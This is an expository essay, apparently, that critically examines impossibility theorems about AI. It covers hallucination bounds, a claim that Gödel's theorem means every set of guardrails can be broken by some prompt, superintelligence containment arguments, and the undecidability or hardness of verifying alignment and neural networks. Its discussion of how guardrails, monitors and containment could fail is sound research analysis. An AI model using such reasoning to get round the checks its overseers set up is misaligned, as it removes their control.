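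They think the theorem does not apply to models that draw on external knowledge, because these models receive information about f beyond their training examples. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, similarly propose retrieval, or looking up outside documents, as one of two escape routes. External information avoids the limit only if it is about the ground truth in question. A model with a fixed database and fixed tools is still a single program, so diagonalisation produces another ground truth on which the whole system fails.

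### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

A system can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose that users ask question number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. The questions after the twentieth then have a combined probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and all the rest incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users would see an error only about once in a million questions.

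Suzuki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They fix a probability distribution over inputs and a set of acceptable outputs for each input, which need not be computable. Given enough training examples, their method makes the probability of an unacceptable output arbitrarily small, with high probability over the choice of training data. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive, and their answers must be acceptable. The model memorises every example up to a certain length and outputs an empty string for anything else.

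This refutes the claim that diagonalisation forces a noticeable error rate, but it does not show how to build a reliable model. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, covering all inputs of up to 20 characters would take more than 10³⁰ examples by the formula of Suzuki and colleagues. They assume nothing about the ground truth, which leaves no patterns to learn, and they show that no other method can then do much better in the worst case. Real language has many patterns, and practical learning depends on them. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the algorithm rather than from an innate limit. The theorem also does not cover a user who searches for inputs on which the model fails, since that user is not drawing inputs from the training distribution.

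Incompleteness itself need not lead to a hallucination as Suzuki and colleagues define it. For example, standard set theory neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Suzuki and colleagues point out that a model asked whether the hypothesis is true can answer that standard set theory does not settle it.

### Models that can abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. It describes a system that connects a database of questions and answers to a calculator and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither supplies an answer. If the database is correct, the system never outputs a falsehood.

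Xu and colleagues' formal definition would count most of these abstentions as errors, because f requires an output other than "I don't know". But in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world". The calculator does answer unseen questions. It may never have received 3 + 8 before, and it outputs 11, which is a hallucination only in a formal world where 3 + 8 is not 11.

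Kalai and colleagues do derive a limit that affects ordinary questions, but they use statistics rather than diagonalisation. The limit concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. One can use a base model as a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, if it is calibrated (roughly, its probabilities match the actual frequencies) and there are far more possible errors than valid answers.

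Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only guess those missing from its training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. This bound applies to any learning algorithm, computable or not, because the information is missing from the data. Unlike the diagonal theorems, it predicts how often a model will err and on what kind of question.

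Further training can teach a model to abstain, but makes it less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent confident, and giving one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. A guess then gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

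Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* does not rely on computability either, and it mentions Gödel only as an analogy. It proves that when a model's components compete over a fact they all hold, no method of combining their contributions has four desirable properties at once. For the type of network behind most language models, the paper derives a measure of how much more confident the combined output is than the parts. This measure is positive even in a worked example where the model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox". Merging two components on paper also changes the measure but not the model's output. As Karpowicz acknowledges, the theorems therefore do not show that any output is false.

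### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

The table of right answers to short arithmetical questions exists, although no program can produce it for every length. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, similarly found that good networks can exist that training algorithms cannot find. Their examples come from problems like reconstructing a medical image from a scan that takes fewer measurements than the image has unknown values. A standard method picks an image that minimizes a certain sum among all those that fit the measurements, and the network has to compute that image.

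*Can Stable and Accurate Neural Networks Be Computed?* (2021), the preprint of this work, sets out the theorem in full. The training algorithm can obtain the measurements, and the description of how the scanner took them, to any finite precision it asks for. For every problem of this kind, a network exists that gives the right answers on the sample measurements. But for any whole number K above 2, there is a class of problems with the following properties:

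- No algorithm can produce networks accurate to K digits throughout the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data.

A small example shows how a problem can have a solution that no algorithm can reliably find. Suppose we want numbers x and y that satisfy x + ay = 1 and make |x| + |y| as small as possible. If a is slightly below 1, the solution is x = 1 and y = 0. If a is slightly above 1, x is 0 and y is just under 1. Suppose every approximation to a that the algorithm has read is exactly 1. It must eventually stop reading and give an answer, but a could still be on either side of 1, and no answer is close to both solutions. An algorithm that tosses a coin cannot succeed more than half the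 time in both cases.

A University of Cambridge press release about this work, *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI*, traces the paradox back to Gödel and Turing. The resemblance to their results is loose, since Colbrook and colleagues' theorem would, as they note, hold even for machines that could solve the halting problem. More computing power would not help, because any finite amount of data is compatible with two different answers.

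The theorem covers all training algorithms, but only on specially constructed classes of problems, and the unavoidable error can be very small. Colbrook and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples with 19 measurements of 20 unknowns. For K = 3, the target error was at most 0.001, and the networks' errors were about 0.003. For K = 6, the target was one millionth, and the errors were between 1.5 and 3 millionths. More precise training data did not reduce the errors to the target in either case. Few users would notice an error of three millionths, but for K = 1 the errors were between 0.26 and 0.3, which could matter a great deal.

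Whether a real scanner poses such a problem depends on its measurements. Colbrook and colleagues prove that under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, an algorithm can compute networks that are accurate and stable, meaning small changes in the measurements cause only small changes in the image. The error falls exponentially as layers are added, down to a level set by the noise and by how well the image fits the proof's assumptions. The press release adds that not all AI is inherently flawed.

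*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that for many simple classification problems, training a network of fixed design produces an inaccurate or unstable network, even though accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always approximate the weights that minimise the training error of a certain small network. But users depend on the function a network computes, and very different weights can produce almost the same outputs. The paper notes that its theorem does not rule out approximating the best network's function.

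## Does Gödel's theorem show that no fixed guardrails can secure a language model?

Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitoring programs that developers put around a language model to block harmful requests and outputs. Xu and colleagues recommended them as a remedy for errors that no model can avoid. But guardrails are programs too, and Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that logic limits what they can block. The article appeared in the May–June 2026 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

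The preprint's abstract describes the result as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. The journal's abstract doesn't mention Gödel, but NIST's press release of 9 June 2026, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, does. According to the release, there will "always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules", and an attacker only has to find it. Journalists repeated the claim, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

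### Policies, checkers and proofs

An organisation that runs a language model adopts a policy, Π, that specifies which prompts are unacceptable. Vassilev defines Γ as the set of prompts that Π "deems unacceptable and blocks". In this sense, a system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the others, and it is secure if attackers cannot force it to do otherwise.

Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, C. Given a sentence T and a proposed proof p, C returns 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof of T that C can verify. Vassilev's term "checker" covers every kind of guardrail, from cleaning training data to running programs that screen prompts and outputs.

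A prompt filter takes a prompt and returns "block" or "allow", whereas C takes a sentence and a proof. One could build a filter from C by blocking a prompt x whenever C accepts a proof of "x is unacceptable under Π". Vassilev gives a sentence of this kind as an example of T, but the proof of the main theorem uses a different sentence.

The proof also requires Γ to be infinite. Vassilev argues that a finite Γ would have a longest prompt, and that putting a harmless request in front of it would produce a longer prompt that is still unacceptable. This argument holds for most realistic policies, but not for a policy that blocks only one exact string.

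### The proof of Theorem 2

By Theorem 2, for every checker C there is a true statement T, about something the policy forbids, for which C accepts no proof. The argument adapts Chaitin's proof that, for almost all strings with high Kolmogorov complexity, a formal system cannot prove that their complexity is high.

1. Choose a whole number n. For each prompt x in Γ, let T(x) be the sentence "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
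2. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T(x) is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
3. Write a program A that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, shortest first, and runs C on every combination. If C ever accepts a proof of T(x), A outputs x and stops.
4. The number n takes up about log₂ n bits of A, and the rest of A stays the same whatever n is. For large enough n, A is therefore shorter than n bits.
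5. Suppose A stopped and output x. Then C would have accepted a proof of T(x), so T(x) would be true, and every program that outputs x would be longer than n bits. But A outputs x and is shorter than that. So A never stops.
6. C therefore accepts no proof of T(x) for any x in Γ, although T(x) is true for infinitely many of them.

This proof is valid if a program can go through the prompts in Γ, as step 3 requires. The problem is Vassilev's inference from it that there are "adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

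### From an unprovable sentence to a successful attack

T(x) is about the length of the programs that output x, not whether x is harmful or whether a filter lets x through. C may be able to prove that x is unacceptable even if it can't prove that x is complex. Every prompt in the proof comes from Γ, which by definition contains only prompts that the policy blocks.

The proof also does not use the fact that the prompts in Γ are harmful. If we replace Γ with the set of polite questions about the weather, the same six steps show that C cannot prove the complexity of some question in that set. This does not imply that the model is unable to answer the question.

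On a more charitable reading, Γ is the set of prompts that the guardrails ought to block, whether or not they succeed. But in step 3, A has to go through every prompt in Γ up to a given length, so it must contain a test for whether a prompt up to that length is in Γ. That test would be a perfect guardrail, because a developer could run it on every incoming prompt and block the ones it flags. Vassilev's proof would therefore assume that a perfect guardrail exists, which is the opposite of what it is meant to show. The proof would also work if a program could only list the prompts in Γ, without being able to recognise the prompts outside it, but the conclusion would still be about complexity, not about which prompts get through.

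A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the conclusion as NIST states it. With this filter, Γ contains all prompts, so Theorem 2 applies, and some prompts have a complexity that C cannot prove. But an attacker gets nothing out of the system, because no prompt reaches the model.

Or suppose the policy is to block any prompt that contains the word "bomb". A program can enforce this rule perfectly by reading each prompt through once. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes the same point about outputs, for any finite list of banned phrases and for many patterns that are more complicated. Infinitely many prompts contain the word, so Theorem 2 applies again, but no prompt evades the rule. Someone could ask about explosives in other words, but that request would comply with the rule and would show only that the rule does not cover everything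 its author wanted to prevent.

To justify NIST's summary, Theorem 2 would have to require guardrails to let acceptable prompts through and to judge prompts by their meaning or effects. It requires neither, so it does not exclude a useless filter that blocks everything or a crude one that looks for a single word.

The finite number of guardrails, which the release emphasises, doesn't help the argument either, because a single rule, such as the one about the word "bomb", can cover infinitely many prompts. Finiteness matters when a guardrail is a list of individual items. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist of programs can catch all the programs that share a dangerous behaviour, because there are infinitely many such programs.

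Fixed guardrails can secure a model when they permit only a finite list of items. For example, a museum's staff could check a chatbot's answers to a thousand questions, then set it to accept only those questions. No prompt would get it to do anything else. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for "symbolic" guardrails on AI agents in specific commercial settings. These guardrails enforce requirements through fixed rules rather than another network's judgement, and the paper presents them as a practical path towards guarantees.

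### The length of the checker

In step 4, Vassilev treats everything in A except n as a constant. That constant includes the whole text of C and the test for membership in Γ. The contradiction in step 5 therefore arises only when n exceeds roughly the combined length of the guardrails, just as the bound in Chaitin's theorem grows with the length of the axioms.

Suppose one of the guardrails is a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, which take up two gigabytes when written out in full. Since a prompt's complexity is never much greater than its length, the proof doesn't cover prompts shorter than about two gigabytes.

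This matters for Theorem 3, Vassilev's version for real systems, which have a bounded context. Γ then contains only finitely many prompts, and Vassilev distinguishes two cases. Either the programs of at most n bits can together output every prompt in Γ, or they miss at least one.

If they miss none, T(x) is false for every x in Γ. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied, because C accepts no proof of T(x). But the theorem is supposed to be about a true sentence that C cannot prove, and any sound checker rejects a false one.

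If the programs miss some prompt, Vassilev reuses the earlier search program and again lets n grow until the program is shorter than n bits. But in a bounded context, n cannot grow indefinitely. Once n exceeds the complexity of every blocked prompt, T(x) is false for all of them, which is the other case. The argument works only if some n is larger than the search program's length in bits but smaller than the complexity of some blocked prompt.

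Many real systems have no such n. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a context of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits, 500 times fewer than the network with a billion weights. Vassilev assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts, but the proof depends on the guardrails' length rather than their number.

Theorem 3 has a counterexample even for sentences of the form T(x). Each of the finitely many prompts has a definite complexity, so a checker could store them all in a table and accept T(x) whenever it is true. Nobody knows how to compile this table, but it exists, as does the table of right answers to short arithmetical questions.

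Theorems 4 and 5 repeat the two arguments for all prompts instead of only the blocked ones. Theorem 4 is essentially Chaitin's theorem and is correct, while Theorem 5 has the same gap as Theorem 3. Vassilev concludes that AI systems "will never be able to prove" some truths, though they may still discover and prove things that no human knows.

Gödel's theorem supports the claim that no fixed guardrails can secure a language model only for one fixed checker at a time. A system that lacks a proof may also still give the right answer.

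### Theorems that are about guardrails

Amer and colleagues, who do not cite Vassilev, prove a theorem that includes the missing requirements. Their theorem is about outputs rather than prompts. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a program that always halts and either blocks or passes each output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

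If a policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, if we have an exact guard, we can decide whether a string w is forbidden by searching for a prompt and a set of random numbers that make the model output w, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends, because the model can produce every string. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, since a guard with finitely many errors could be made exact by storing a list of exceptions. For such a policy, even a guard that makes random choices misjudges some output with a probability of at least one half.

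Gödel's theorem does apply to a policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and permits every true one. Arithmetical truth is undecidable, so no guard can enforce this policy exactly. But if Peano arithmetic is sound, a developer can still block every false sentence by using a guard that passes a sentence only when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic within a million steps. Because of incompleteness, this guard also blocks some true sentences, which makes the model less useful but no less secure.

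The same is true of every undecidable policy in Amer and colleagues' setting. A guard that stops all forbidden outputs is secure, but it must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues warn that such a guard is not automatically the safe choice, because a blocked output might contain a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

They also note that their theorem does not rule out an exact guard when output length is limited. A finite table can serve as one, although for an undecidable policy no program can produce the right table for every limit. Infinitely many errors can also be rare. Even for an undecidable policy, a guard could pass the permitted outputs among the most common ones and block everything else. It would never let through a forbidden output, and it could wrongly block a permitted one less than once in a thousand uses. The difficulty is finding out which of the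 common outputs are permitted, since no program can do this for every finite set.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that runs only those with machine-checkable evidence that a rulebook permits them. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of n bits omits some harmless program of about n bits. Like the program behind the Gödel sentence, the omitted program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and it performs a forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook therefore cannot permit the program, so it searches forever and does no harm.

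The gatekeeper can add the omitted program to the rulebook, but the new rulebook is longer and omits another program. Vassilev, quoted by NIST, describes a similar cycle in which one adds statements to a theory to deal with its contradictions and then "it happens again". Adding axioms can fill gaps in a theory, but it cannot remove a contradiction. In Pérez-Acle's cycle, however, each failure is a harmless program that the gatekeeper rejects, and no attack succeeds. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction comes from specially designed programs rather than typical ones.

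Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, come closer to the result that NIST announced. They require a filter to accept innocent prompts, and they prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some specially constructed language models no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

### The advice to keep testing

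Vassilev advises organisations to employ "red teams" to look for prompts that defeat the guardrails before attackers find them, to update the guardrails continuously, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. If Theorem 2 did show that every policy has a prompt that defeats it, this would also apply to the updated policy, so the theorem would give no reason to expect the update to help. The empirical reason to follow the advice is that researchers and attackers have repeatedly found prompts that get past the guardrails of deployed systems.

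Vassilev also gives an informal argument that does not depend on the theorem. Language is so ambiguous that people can express the same harmful intent in practically unlimited ways, and a filter has to work out what each prompt means. This explains why guardrails that judge meaning are hard to build, and why a rule that a program can enforce perfectly may still not prevent what its author meant it to prevent. It does not show that every such guardrail must fail, since a filter may recognise a harmful intent even in wordings that nobody has tried.

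## Does Rice's theorem make alignment impossible to verify?

Guardrails check a model's inputs and outputs during use, but a developer might prefer to know in advance that the model will never do anything forbidden. Several writers argue that Rice's theorem makes alignment impossible to verify. The theorem says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. On their account, alignment is such a property because an AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend.

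### From halting to harm

The best-known version concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a function, Harm, that would take any program and any input and decide whether running the program on that input will harm humans. A controller could then allow the harmless runs and block the rest.

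Suppose a program, Harm, could decide whether any given program harms people. For any program T and input I, we could write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people in a finite time. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm could be used to decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof is correct and does not need Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, but this does not affect the proof. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that the theorem covers only properties of input-output behaviour. Other properties, such as whether a program ever reaches a particular instruction, can still be undecidable.

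Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from all programs to a single superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. For every T and I, some state of the world would then make the machine run HaltHarm on them. Under these assumptions, no program can predict for all inputs whether the machine will do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible.

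But containment requires less than prediction. In their model, harm comes from an explicit operation, HarmHumans. A controller could run the machine one step at a time and stop it whenever that operation came next. This would keep HaltHarm from ever hurting anyone, without the controller needing to know whether T halts. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this by having their controller decide at the start whether to allow the whole run. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites their theorem as a limit on runtime monitoring, but the theorem does not establish such a limit. A monitor may well miss real harmful acts because they carry no such label, but that problem is unrelated to halting.

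Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of impossibility theorems. They list "uncontainability" (the result of Alfonseca and colleagues) and "unverifiability" as corollaries of Rice's theorem. They conclude that nobody can ever prove a system 100 per cent safe, although probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Their reasons are that deductive systems have limits and that we do not know the axioms of the physical world. The second is a good reason to doubt that a proof about a program establishes how the program will affect people, but it applies equally to a proof that a bridge will stand. The first shows only that a method for all programs must sometimes err or fail to answer. A verifier that certifies a program only when it has found a proof of safety need never certify an unsafe one.

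### All programs or one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made the main objection within weeks. According to its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

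Two short programs show where the difficulty lies. Suppose an assistant must never print a certain forbidden text.

- Program A reads a request and prints "I can't help with that."
- Program B reads a request and goes through every string of symbols that is no longer than the request, checking whether it is a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZF. If it finds no such proof, it prints "I can't help with that." If it finds one, it prints the forbidden text.

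If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, A and B give the same answer to every request. Anyone can certify A by reading its one instruction. B is aligned if and only if ZF is consistent, and ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A verifier that relies on proofs in ZF can therefore certify B only if ZF is inconsistent, in which case B is unsafe.

Alignment depends only on behaviour, so a method that decided it would have to give the same verdict on A and B, which behave identically. It would also have to classify every harmless program correctly, no matter how obscurely the program was written. But a practical verifier can certify A and reject B, and a developer who wants B's behaviour can use A.

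*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. CSER had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program. That does not make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing which programs to carry out.

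CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody builds a language model to be like either A or B. Training selects weights for their results, regardless of whether anyone can prove anything about them. So neither Rice's theorem nor the objection to it settles whether anyone can certify a particular network. Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, concedes that the general results are about the worst case and leave room for restricted systems that are easy to verify.

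### Systems built to be provable

One response is to build only systems that come with a proof of alignment. Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed this in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and expanded it in the 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that someone has written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. They start from a finite set of parts that provably satisfy the judge and a finite set of operations that provably preserve this property. Developers can combine these into infinitely many systems, all aligned by construction.

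Much of the work is finding operations whose results the judge will still approve. Suppose the judge approves any number up to 100. Taking the smaller of two approved numbers always gives an approved number, but adding them may not, since 60 + 70 = 130. Großmann makes a similar point about society, where aligned systems can form a harmful collective.

Melo and colleagues' simplest construction is a filter. The computer runs the network and passes the output to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. In their example, a network outputs a number meant to be the probability that a picture shows a cat, and the filter forces the number to be between 0 and 1.

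This is a stronger answer to Rice's theorem than it may seem, because the filter never intervenes if the original system was already aligned. The filtered system then behaves in exactly the same way and has an easy proof of alignment. For example, adding a filter for the forbidden text makes Program B provable. Given a judge, insisting on a proof therefore need not exclude any aligned behaviour by systems that always halt. It only adds the computation needed to run the judge. The guarantee is as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

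Melo and colleagues also require that the system halt, because otherwise the judge may never receive an output to check. A single pass through a network always halts, but an agent that runs a network in a loop may not. Stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps solves this. They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time, which they say guarantees halting. That is true only if the system maximises that function, but whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers specified is what they set out to determine.

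Melo and colleagues go too far in claiming that once halting is decidable, alignment is too. For any program T, consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints the forbidden text if T has stopped by then and a harmless text otherwise. This program always halts, but it is aligned only if T runs forever. A method that decided alignment for all programs that halt on every input would therefore decide the halting problem. Their procedure works because they also fix the input length at L bits. One can then run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and show each result to the judge, although they acknowledge that this is intractable.

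Guaranteed halting makes some properties decidable, so Rice's theorem needs a qualification for programs that always halt. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) identifies these properties for any class of always-halting programs that a program can list. Some concern the outputs on finitely many inputs, which one can find by running the program. Others compare a program with earlier ones on the list. One such property is that, for every n, some program among the first n on the list has the same first n outputs as the program being tested. The fiftieth program is itself among the first n once n reaches 50, so only 49 cases need checking. Hoyrup proves that every decidable property is a combination, possibly infinite, of these two kinds. "Never prints the forbidden text" is not decidable in general even for programs that always halt, as the example with T shows.

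### Finite machines and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not help. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of web pages and the links between them. First-order logic can express statements about all or some of the objects, for instance "every page links to some page", which is true in some finite structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures, provided the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects.

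The proof again uses halting. For every program T, one can write a sentence that describes a run of T from start to finish, with objects for the moments in time and the memory cells. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if T halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if T runs forever. If a program could list all the sentences true in all finite structures, it could be used to list all the programs that run forever, which no program can do.

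Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed finite structure is safe, but objects that a self-modifying system might end up in any configuration, so a safety certificate would have to cover all possible finite hardware.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out such a certificate because, like Rice's theorem, it excludes only a general method, in this case one that works for every sentence. A particular sentence can have a proof that covers all finite structures at once. For example, one can prove by induction that every finite, non-empty line of objects has a last object. The proof that a filtered system satisfies its judge also works on hardware of any size. Furthermore, the theorem applies only if there is no upper limit on the size of the structures. If a developer limits memory, only finitely many configurations remain, and exhaustive search can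 in principle check them all.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite structure can take too long, comparing the task to solving chess, and concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all cases. Developers can still give up completeness. A fast, sound verifier that answers "unknown" about program B can be useful, provided it does not give that answer about nearly everything.

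The paper wrongly treats Peano arithmetic as lying outside first-order logic, when it is a first-order theory with a separate induction axiom for each formula. This mistake leads the paper to offer designers a choice between first-order logic, which supposedly "does not contain" Peano arithmetic, and second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets of objects but has no complete proof system. First-order axioms cannot describe the natural numbers uniquely, because any that are true of the natural numbers are also true of other structures, which contain additional, infinitely large "numbers". Peano arithmetic's Gödel sentence is true of the natural numbers but false in some of these other structures, which is why Peano arithmetic does not prove it. Incompleteness therefore already arises in first-order logic, and a designer cannot avoid it by staying there. The mistake invalidates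 the paper's choice between the two logics, but doesn't affect its statement of Gödel's theorem.

### Systems that change themselves

The paper's second argument concerns systems that rewrite their own programs. Gumbau Mezquita models an update as a computable rule that turns the text of a system into the text of its successor. The theorem is that, for certain update rules, no program can decide for every system whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if we know the current system is safe, no program can decide whether the next version will be. If so, we could give lasting safety certificates only to systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

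The inference fails on the paper's own example, where "safe" means that the program gives an answer on every input. The update makes the program run forever on every input except 0, so the next version is never safe. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can always correctly answer "no". The question in the theorem is undecidable only because answering it requires finding out whether the current system is safe, which is already known in the inference.

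The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose a harmless system stores the text of a program T, and the update makes it run T and then print the forbidden text. The next version is safe only if T never halts, and no program can decide that for every T. But a developer can choose the update rule. If updates may replace the network but never the filter, every version satisfies the judge, and one proof covers them all, even if the system's behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts elsewhere in the paper that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, with some loss of self-improvement.

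Another theorem in the paper concerns verifiers that check a system's outputs on finitely many inputs and certify the system if all of them are acceptable. For any such verifier, some system behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, so the verifier certifies it. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. The paper extends the conclusion to all verifiers, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can also read the program. For example, the proof that program A never prints the forbidden text takes one line and covers infinitely many requests.

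### What verifiability costs

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted classes of programs but dismissed them, arguing that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary, so a machine could solve them without running arbitrary programs.

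For any programming language in which every program halts, diagonalisation yields a program that also always halts but computes something the language cannot express. This applies to all of Hoyrup's examples, which include the functions computable in polynomial time and the functions that Peano arithmetic can prove always return an answer. In the latter case, the missing functions have no practical importance, because any program for one will, on infinitely many inputs, exceed any given time limit that Peano arithmetic can prove computable. Stopping a system after 2²⁰⁰ steps would also make no practical difference, since no computer will ever run that many.

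Exhaustive checking is feasible only under far more severe restrictions. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable scale, with about 32 final states for human specialists to examine. But an input of only ten ordinary characters, or 80 bits, already has 2⁸⁰ possible values. Verifying anything larger requires a proof that uses the system's structure, and restricting the system to structures that allow such proofs may make it less capable.

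Other designs have different tradeoffs. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a system that must prove each action safe before taking it will miss safe actions whose proofs are too long. A system that must stop for a new certificate after every update loses time. Limiting how far ahead a system plans makes its decisions easier to check but prevents it from accounting for long-term consequences.

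## For which networks is verification undecidable?

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, but a neural network is a far more restricted kind of program that only multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions, so verifying it is not automatically undecidable. Researchers have had to determine for each architecture whether a complete verifier (one that decides every case) can exist. The answer depends on how many times the network runs, which functions its neurons apply, how long its inputs may be and how precisely the computer stores its numbers.

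Most of these results concern reachability, the question of whether some allowed input leads the network to a forbidden output. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, but possible to define robustness for a classifier. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog". The allowed inputs might be all pictures whose brightness values differ from the original by at most 1 per cent, and the forbidden outputs might be those that score another label above "dog". If no allowed input leads to a forbidden output, a verifier can certify the classifier as robust around that picture.

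### One pass through a ReLU network

A ReLU neuron replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values alone. A small network in Bollig's lecture notes computes the larger of two numbers x and y as ReLU(x − y) + y. If x is at least y, the output is x, and otherwise it is y. Both formulas are linear, so we can use standard methods for linear inequalities to verify that the output never exceeds 1 when x and y lie between 0 and 1.

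This method works for a single pass through any ReLU network, because each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. Reachability is therefore decidable. Each reachability question is a sentence about real numbers that uses only addition, comparison and fixed constants. Such sentences belong to the theory of the reals, which Tarski proved complete and decidable, so incompleteness does not arise.

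The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or more than 10⁹⁰. If somebody names the right case, though, it is easy to check. Problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time make up the class NP, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that ReLU verification is at least as hard as every problem in NP. (Strictly, this is about finding a violation. Establishing that there is none is the mirror-image problem, which is coNP-complete.)

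Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is still NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. With one neuron per layer, it can be solved in polynomial time. The case of two neurons per layer is open.

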